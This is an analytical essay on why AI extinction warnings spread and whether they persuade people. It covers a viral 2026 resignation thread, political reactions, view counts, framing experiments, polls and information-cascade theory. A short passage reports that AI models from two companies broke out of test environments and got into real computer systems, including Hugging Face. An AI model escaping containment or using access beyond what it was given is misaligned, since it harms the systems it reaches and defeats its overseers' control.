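Editorial freedom is harder to judge from outside. Green's statement is good evidence that he had it, since few sponsors would ask a presenter to call their central fear silly. Fellows and grantees have less freedom than a star with millions of followers. A creator who hopes for a second grant may avoid such criticism, even if nobody has asked them to hold back.

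Paying for a claim doesn't make it false. As Adelstein says, the fact that some rich people agree with a warning is no argument against it, and the same goes for Andreessen's claims about growth. Donors often fund an argument because it already convinced them. The funding does matter when counting how many people independently agree. Someone who hears the same warning from a think tank, a YouTube channel and a newspaper reporter may think three people reached that judgement separately, when one donor helped to pay for all of them. Similarly, 80 accounts on X recommending articles in favour of the industry may be the work of one marketing firm.

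## Why did one resignation post in September 2026 draw over 100 million views?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher whom few people outside the industry had heard of, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within a day his post had 100 million views, ten times as many as Spartz's video about an AI "murder" got with the help of a new title. More senior people had already left AI companies with similar warnings, but had drawn far smaller audiences.

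### What Coxon wrote

Coxon posted the thread of seven short posts shortly after 8 p.m. Washington time. In the first, he said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

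Most news reports repeated a line from the third post, in which Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press admitted their fear in private.

He then explained why he thought such people keep building it. He thought many at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private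 company's Slack", meaning its office chat program.

The thread's ending is more hopeful than most of the coverage. Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together, though he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

The third post is a claim about what other people believe, but some reports, including TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), presented the prediction as Coxon's own. The distinction matters because he was well placed to know what his colleagues thought. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts the thread as testimony about the mood inside the companies, but says Coxon has not explained how a superintelligence would kill every human.

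### From Tuesday night to Sunday

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied 83 minutes after the first post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

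Hubinger's estimate of a one in ten chance covered the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's decade ends in 2030. Several reports merged the two and gave the chance as one in ten over about three years. Hubinger also described the risk from current models as low. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought members of Congress should know that the people making AI held such views.

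Many members of Congress had heard about the thread by Wednesday afternoon. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually talks about beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Cruz's statement is more informative, because Sanders had been calling for a ban before Coxon's thread. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published about eight hours before the thread, described efforts to pass such bans in the United States and Britain.

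Dozens of other members called for action, but the House of Representatives had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of wanting a broad AI bill. One senior Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who came with extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees would not have to learn about the subject.

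That evening Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper. He said that today's AI does not threaten civilisation, but that its rate of improvement frightens him. His interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, complicates the thread. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners. "Neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore more a judgement about taking part in the race at all than a report of misconduct he had witnessed.

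On Thursday a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while Paul Christiano wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. By Friday more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that this was not the right approach. Gathering that many signatures normally takes longer than three days, so the campaign had probably begun before the thread and gained publicity from it. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime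 Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), a principle most AI companies could endorse.

Amodei published an essay on Saturday calling for a slower pace. On Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer who writes as paddo (2026) argues that the two men agreed on the problem but not on the remedy. Coxon was prepared to stop improving models for a time, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In paddo's view, the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That judgment looks too harsh in hindsight, because by November Amodei was proposing that governments should be able to block risky training.

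### A hundred million what?

Reported view counts differ because the total kept rising all week. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported 104 million views on Wednesday afternoon. Mills reported over 115 million that evening, about 23 hours after the post, and VandeHei and Allen reported 142 million by Thursday morning. Growth then slowed, and the post had 167 million views when Geudens (2026) embedded it in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* around 12 September. It had 169 million on both 13 and 15 September.

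X counts a view each time it displays a post, so someone who scrolled past this one three times could have added three views. Yet an Associated Press story, which ran in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Constantin repeated a similar claim from Wired. Likes are closer to a count of people, because an account can like a post only once. The post had 791,000 likes when it appeared in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), or about one for every 214 views. The number of people who saw it must lie between the number of likes and the number of views, but nobody outside X can say where.

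The total of over 100 million views also counts only the first post, whose closest reference to extinction is that the companies are gambling with lives. On 10 September, when the first post had about 150 million views, the third, which claimed that AI could kill everyone, had 24.1 million, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Many more people will have met that claim in the news or in Hubinger's reply, but most views of the first post did not lead to a view of the third.

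Even so, the gap between Coxon and his predecessors is too wide to be explained by how views were counted. The figures for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Author and date | Position | Message | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | By September 2026 |
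| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer, February 2026 | Running an AI start-up | AI will soon do much of the work people do at a computer | Tens of millions | Within days |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | About 150 million | After 45 hours |

After two days, Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's, and it eventually drew about 28 times as many as Leike's. Leike's post was a complaint about one company's priorities, though Lichtenberg calls it "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma wrote about several crises, only one of which was AI. Neither told readers that the people building AI expected it might kill them within a few years. Coxon's blunter wording may therefore explain part of the gap, as Ladish's experience with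 strangers in bars suggests.

Shumer's essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, found an enormous audience on X even though he did not work for a leading laboratory and was not resigning. It compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had yet noticed Covid, and was about jobs rather than extinction. Its success shows that a long warning about AI could already reach that many people, although Sharma's warning that month did not.

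### Colleagues who agreed

Leike and Sharma were also insiders, and unlike Coxon, both had worked directly on safety. Being an insider therefore can't explain why his post drew so much more attention than theirs. But Coxon also had immediate support from people who still worked at the company. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". In paddo's view, this support fully explains the difference, because one person's claim becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment research confirms it and attaches a number.

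Hubinger's reply could have brought many readers to the thread, since he posted it while the thread was still new. By 10 September it had 37.2 million views. But he was quoting the third post, which had only a sixth as many views as the first. If most readers had come through his reply, we might expect the third post to have had a larger share. His support may have mattered more through the press, because it gave reporters a second source and a headline.

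Timing also rules out some other explanations. About two-thirds of the eventual views had come by Wednesday evening, before Cooper's interview could have had much effect and before Mills revealed that Coxon had given up his shares, which the thread doesn't mention. Giving up the shares may have persuaded people that he was sincere, but it became known too late to have made the post popular.

### The summer's escapes and the staff letter

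In July OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both companies paused some of their tests. At the end of the month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

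These events could have helped Coxon in two ways. Readers who had seen the news in July had a recent example of AI doing something its makers did not intend, and Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. The letter also made it easier for his colleagues to speak. Bristow and colleagues describe an imaginary laboratory where sixty people are afraid but only two say so. After July, a worried researcher at Anthropic could see over a thousand names on the letter.

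But that mostly explains the replies, and nearly all the views came from strangers. The letter was signed by people far more senior than Coxon and came closer to the escapes, yet Lichtenberg counts it among the earlier warnings that did not cause a comparable stir. Perhaps its request for pacing tools was too dull for people to share.

### Anger about data centres

Lichtenberg puts more weight on opposition to data centres, which has little to do with superintelligence. These buildings house the chips that run AI and use a lot of electricity, and many Americans do not want one nearby. Several pollsters found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, Gallup and YouGov polls found at least 71% of respondents opposed to a data centre in their area, making it less welcome than a nuclear power station. In a Reuters/Ipsos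 survey, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both welcomed the industry, then moved to restrict it.

People who already resent an industry have a reason to share an accusation against it, even if they have no view on extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no such resentment to help spread his warning. This resentment would also help explain why politicians of both parties responded so fast two months before an election. VandeHei and Allen report that the companies were already afraid of losing control of the politics before Coxon posted.

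The polls can't show whether the people who shared the post were angry about electricity bills. Many X users live outside the United States and have little reason to resent American data centres. Sharma's resignation fits the theory because he left just as opinion was turning, but Shumer found his audience in the same month.

### Luck, and 48 songs

Coxon may also have been lucky. If people are more likely to look at posts that others are already looking at, a small early advantage can grow into a huge one, and an equally good post without that advantage will get little attention.

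Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in Music Lab, an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds". Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world, so the eight worlds were in effect independent repeats of the same process.

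The hits were bigger in the worlds with visible counts, and they differed from one world to another. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came 26th among the people who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. The best songs still seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

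X resembles that last version because it displays counts and tends to recommend posts that are already getting a response. But downloading a free song involves no risk or commitment, while a researcher who publicly endorses a claim about human extinction might lose a job. Newspaper coverage can also spread a post beyond the site, which could not happen to songs in the experiment.

Coxon told CNN that he had at first planned only to quit, but then decided that his resignation should do some good by spreading. Sceptics cited by paddo say that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. This points to a planned launch, which is normal for anyone with something to announce. But it doesn't mean he could have planned 169 million views, since most such launches get little attention.

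### Why one case can't decide

Between February and September, the models escaped, the staff wrote their letter, opinion turned against data centres and an election drew near. Coxon's wording was also blunter than Sharma's, and his colleagues backed him. Because all of these changed together, comparing the two cases cannot show which factors mattered. Nobody can repeat that Tuesday night without Hubinger's reply to see whether the post would still have spread, the way Salganik and his colleagues could repeatedly test how popular the same song became.

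Luck and preparation are also compatible explanations. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year resign from AI companies with a public warning, and that each warning has a 1% chance of going viral in a calm year and a 5% chance in an angry one. At least one will then go viral in 18% of calm years and 64% of angry ones. The public mood greatly affects whether any post like Coxon's takes off, but even in an angry year any particular warning will almost certainly fail, and which one succeeds is close to random. Seeing at least one go viral is evidence of an angry year, because it is about three and a half times as likely in an angry year as in a calm one, but it doesn't show what people were angry about.

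More cases would help explain the post's reach, especially a resignation that colleagues endorsed and the public ignored, or one that spread widely without any endorsement. It would also help to know how many of the 169 million views came from followers, from X's recommendations and from links in news stories, but X's public counter gives only the total.

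## Does hearing these messages change what people think?

Engagement counts on X can't show whether Coxon's thread changed anyone's mind. Comparing people who read warnings about AI with people who don't would prove little either, because worried people are more likely to seek out the warnings. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a warning and then asking everyone the same questions.

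### Five headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which made it harder to pick out flattering results later.

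Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

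The catastrophe headlines modestly raised participants' ratings of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or be capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but that rise could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

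Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, it rose by 0.18 points among people who had read about catastrophe. The best evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts from present harms came from the second experiment, in which those readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and in the third experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few striking results would occur by chance, and the failure to repeat this one is strong evidence against it.

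Throughout the study, participants thought AI's present harms and its benefits were both more likely than catastrophe. They rated the impact of all three about equally, which is odd because human extinction should rate higher than a biased hiring decision. Some participants may have pictured a catastrophe milder than extinction.

The experiments can't show how long the change lasts. A quarter of a point might vanish by the next morning, or it might grow as someone meets the same claim in a newspaper, a podcast and a friend's post. Only the second possibility matters for an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, and testing it would require weeks of exposure. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the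 expense of present ones.

Surveys of individuals cannot settle one version of the complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, points out that the Zurich results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can easily worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a grant-maker with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them.

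### An hour at Harvard

A public talk gives the argument more time than five headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes talking with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

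*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' answers before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both questionnaires. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing it largely unimpeded.

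The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only move in whole ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary were enough to shift it. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew.

| Heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
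|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift was not just a result of having more room to move. People who know the argument well have presumably already taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them little reason to change their estimates. But newcomers may also defer more readily to a confident speaker. Their confidence in their own answers rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but people swayed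 by a good speaker's delivery would also feel more confident. Only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates, which is too few to support a conclusion.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and was unusual even for Harvard. Before Soares began, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of the students Harvard's undergraduate association surveyed on the same sentence in 2024. We therefore can't infer much from the result about how the talk would affect people who would never have gone.

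Self-selection does not explain why the same people gave different answers an hour later, but something other than persuasion might. There was no comparison group. Forty people filled in only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left because the talk irritated them, the average rise is too high. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so, as with the headline experiments, we don't know whether the change lasted.

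### The missing experiments on speed

No published experiment seems to have tested how accelerationist messages affect an audience. The closest evidence comes from the Zurich studies, in which one group read about AI's benefits. The published article charts that group's ratings, but its discussion is about the warnings. A headline about AI finding tumours is also not an argument for building AI as fast as possible, since someone can believe it and still want the government to slow the companies down.

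Researchers are aware of part of this gap. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested a system that uses AI to help people write a story about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives, proposes that later studies test positive futures and follow people's attitudes over time. The well-funded campaigns for faster development may know more, since advertisers commonly test a message before paying to spread it, but they have little reason to publish what they learn. So there is some evidence that warnings about AI can change people's views slightly, but hardly any on whether Andreessen's manifesto or an advertisement for data centres can.

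### Polls since 2023

Polls can't isolate the effect of one message, but they cover years of news and include people who would never sign up for a talk. The longest run of comparable answers about extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked a very large sample less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, then repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) adds two from 2025.

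| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | Not given |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

Concern in this column fell by ten points in about a year and a half and had not quite recovered by the summer of 2025. It should have risen if each warning added to the effect of the last. The drop fits an effect that fades when news coverage shifts to other topics, though people may also have relaxed because they had started using chatbots and nothing terrible had happened.

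The recovery is less certain than the fall. The June poll has a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll's was similar, the six-point difference between them is only just larger than chance would often produce. *AI 2027* came out between the two polls, but opinion of AI was souring generally. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, a bigger rise than in fear of extinction.

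Earlier questions in a poll can also affect the answers to later ones. YouGov explains that in one of its April 2023 polls, it asked people about AI surpassing humans and about a pause in AI research before asking about extinction. In another, it asked about extinction without asking those questions first.

Answers to questions about AI in general show a different pattern. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Concern jumped in 2023, and about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited ever since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). As with that year's news coverage, a yearly poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

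Gallup's polling with Bentley University shows a similar pattern to YouGov's. Semafor reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31%.

### What Americans thought in 2026

Max Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, distrusts single polls because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five polls. He included only surveys that recruit people at random, which excluded YouGov's and other panels that anyone can join. To show what can go wrong with such panels, he cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. Volunteer panels can still be useful for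 tracking trends, since their errors may stay roughly constant, but the percentages they report at any one time deserve less trust.

The wording of the questions affected the answers in all the ways Roser expected. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Ipsos let people choose extreme answers, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good". Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five polls.

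Four of the five surveys finished before Coxon posted his thread in September, so he can't have caused the mood they recorded. Opinion of AI had already been getting more negative for a year. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of people expecting harm from AI in Quinnipiac's polling has risen 11 points since April 2025. Opinion also depended on what AI was used for. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54%, while the public was almost evenly split on health care.

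In another Quinnipiac poll, in September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). The gap between this and YouGov's 43% from 2025 doesn't show that fear of extinction rose sharply, because YouGov asked about a stronger claim, that AI will "cause the end of the human race". Plenty of people could accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one.

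A better comparison is with the summer of 2023, when YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could, which is close to Quinnipiac's figures three years later. The questions still differ, since YouGov asked about a possibility and Quinnipiac about a worry. But together the results make it hard to argue that the public learned of the danger from Coxon, because most Americans were willing to agree that it existed long before he resigned.

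AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast, a quarter thought it about right, and 8% thought it too slow. That 8% is the closest any of these polls comes to a count of accelerationists, but it probably includes people who have never heard of e/acc and just want better software.

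The 64% figure is also hard to interpret, because people who fear superintelligence would say AI is developing too fast, but so would many who worry only about their jobs or a planned data centre nearby. About eight in ten also wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. As in the news coverage, "human control" doesn't necessarily refer to superintelligence.

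Party seems to matter more than it did. In the 2023 poll, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers about a threat to humanity. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Ten days after Coxon's thread, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These questions also differ from the one in 2023, so the size of the change is unclear. Most Republicans still want AI to slow down, but voters often take cues from their leaders, and a Republican administration on friendly terms with the industry may have reassured some of its supporters.

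### Worried, but about other things first

The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The finding is more believable because the group had good reason to want a different result.

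For a 2025 report, Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and concluded that they expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about. A Swedish follow-up with the think tank Futurion had similar results. Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, and health care was among the few areas where they expected it to help (Futurion, 2026).

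The finding that 73% are concerned about survival is consistent with extinction ranking last, because people can worry about extinction and still worry more about other things. A 2026 YouGov survey shows both patterns. In it, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Reporting either the 41% or the ranking without the other would misrepresent how worried the public is.

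Voting is more like ranking issues by importance than agreeing with statements about them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

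Based on these rounded figures, about 2 in 27 voters who think extinction likely (7%) put AI in their top two, compared with about 4 in 73 of everyone else (5%). Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make hardly any difference to whether a person treats it as a priority. Either these voters think nothing can be done, or the danger feels remote to many of them. Jain leans towards the second explanation and thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until something happens in their own lives. The poll closed in early June, so it can't show whether September's news changed this.

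Campaigners have begun to draw conclusions about which risks to emphasise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Ladish's success with strangers in bars doesn't contradict this, because he was measuring whether people would keep listening, not whether they would act.

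The paper recommends building support around everyday concerns to pressure politicians to pass rules that would reduce AI risks in general. But the resulting rules may address only those everyday concerns. A government could respond to anxiety about jobs with retraining grants and to anxiety about children with age checks, without restricting the development of superintelligence. Opponents could also easily accuse campaigners who privately care most about extinction of hiding their motives.

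### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. The attack started an argument about what warnings about AI might lead someone to do.

Prosecutors allege that he also told security guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In June, police were considering whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search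 For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The suspect may have known their arguments, since the Inquirer reports that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is his and the prosecutors are right about the list, he was probably angry at AI companies in particular and had at least read about the best-known case against them.

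His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, and she accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not asking for that yet.

Both explanations could be true. People who lose touch with reality often build their delusions from whatever is in the news, and in 2026 that included predictions that a few companies were about to kill everyone. Without those predictions, he might have fixed on a different target or hurt nobody. We can't tell which from one case. Millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked no one, so the messages are not enough by themselves to produce violence. They could still push a few unstable people toward it, but a survey of a few thousand people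 wouldn't detect an effect that rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to halt the technology by treaty and, if necessary, by force, which is very different from asking readers to attack executives. A critic could answer that someone who believes the deadline is close and sees governments doing nothing may not respect the distinction. Lehane's complaint is harder to apply consistently. Altman himself signed the extinction statement, so the complaint must be about how some people make the claim, not just the claim itself. Anyone making that complaint would need to show which words went too far.

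## Do people adopt these beliefs from evidence or from each other?

An audience at Harvard raised its estimates of AI risk after an hour with Nate Soares, either because his arguments were good or because people trusted him. Few people have trained a large model or tested one for dangerous behaviour, so almost everyone with a view on AI relies on others for most of what they know about it. This is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when a thousand people appear to agree and nearly all got their opinion from the same few sources.

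### How sensible people copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason correctly can still all copy the same mistake. In its model of an information cascade, people follow earlier choices instead of their own information, even without peer pressure or a wish to fit in.

Suppose people take turns choosing between two answers, A and B. Only one is right, and A and B are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person gets a private hint that is right two times in three. They can see earlier people's choices but not their hints, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

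The first person follows her hint, so if she chooses A, everybody knows that her hint said A. The second person also chooses A if his hint says A. If it says B, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Now suppose that both have chosen A and the third person's hint says B. She can work out how likely those two choices were in each case:

- If A is right, the first person chooses A with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. Multiplied together, that is 5/9.
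- If B is right, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Multiplied together, that is 2/9.

The two choices therefore favour A by 5 to 2. Her own hint is twice as likely if B is right, which reduces the odds to 5 to 4. A still has a 5/9 chance of being right, so she chooses it despite her hint. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same odds as she did, as does everyone after that.

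If A is right, the first two people start a wrong cascade with probability 2/9 and a correct one with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. The group eventually ends up in a wrong cascade about 29% of the time. Somebody who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so the group does barely better than one person. If 101 people showed each other their hints and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

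A belief that spreads by copying can still be true, and in this example the cascade settles on the right answer 5/7 of the time. But the belief is fragile, because the odds stay at 5 to 2 however many people join in. One small piece of news can make a crowd abandon a belief that looked firm. If a public report as reliable as one hint later favours B, the odds drop to 5 to 4, and the next person whose own hint favours B will choose B.

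In the same model, people who can see each other's hints eventually correct an early mistake. People who argue about AI publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, which should help them do the same. But this works only if the posts contain the writers' own information. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that they did, and suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when everything they knew came from perhaps the same ten people. Ten independent hints for A, each right two times in three, favour it by 1,024 to 1, while ten people repeating one hint favour it by only 2 to 1.

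Clarke had no data at that point, but some of the replies describe the process firsthand. One reader had found the case for dangerous AI convincing in 2014 and 2015, but had mostly deferred to Yudkowsky, who seemed much smarter. Another warned that people can think a technical argument has persuaded them when they are really trusting whoever told them about it. A third remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass some threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. The claim traced back to a single source, Demis Hassabis, who turned out to be right about a year later.

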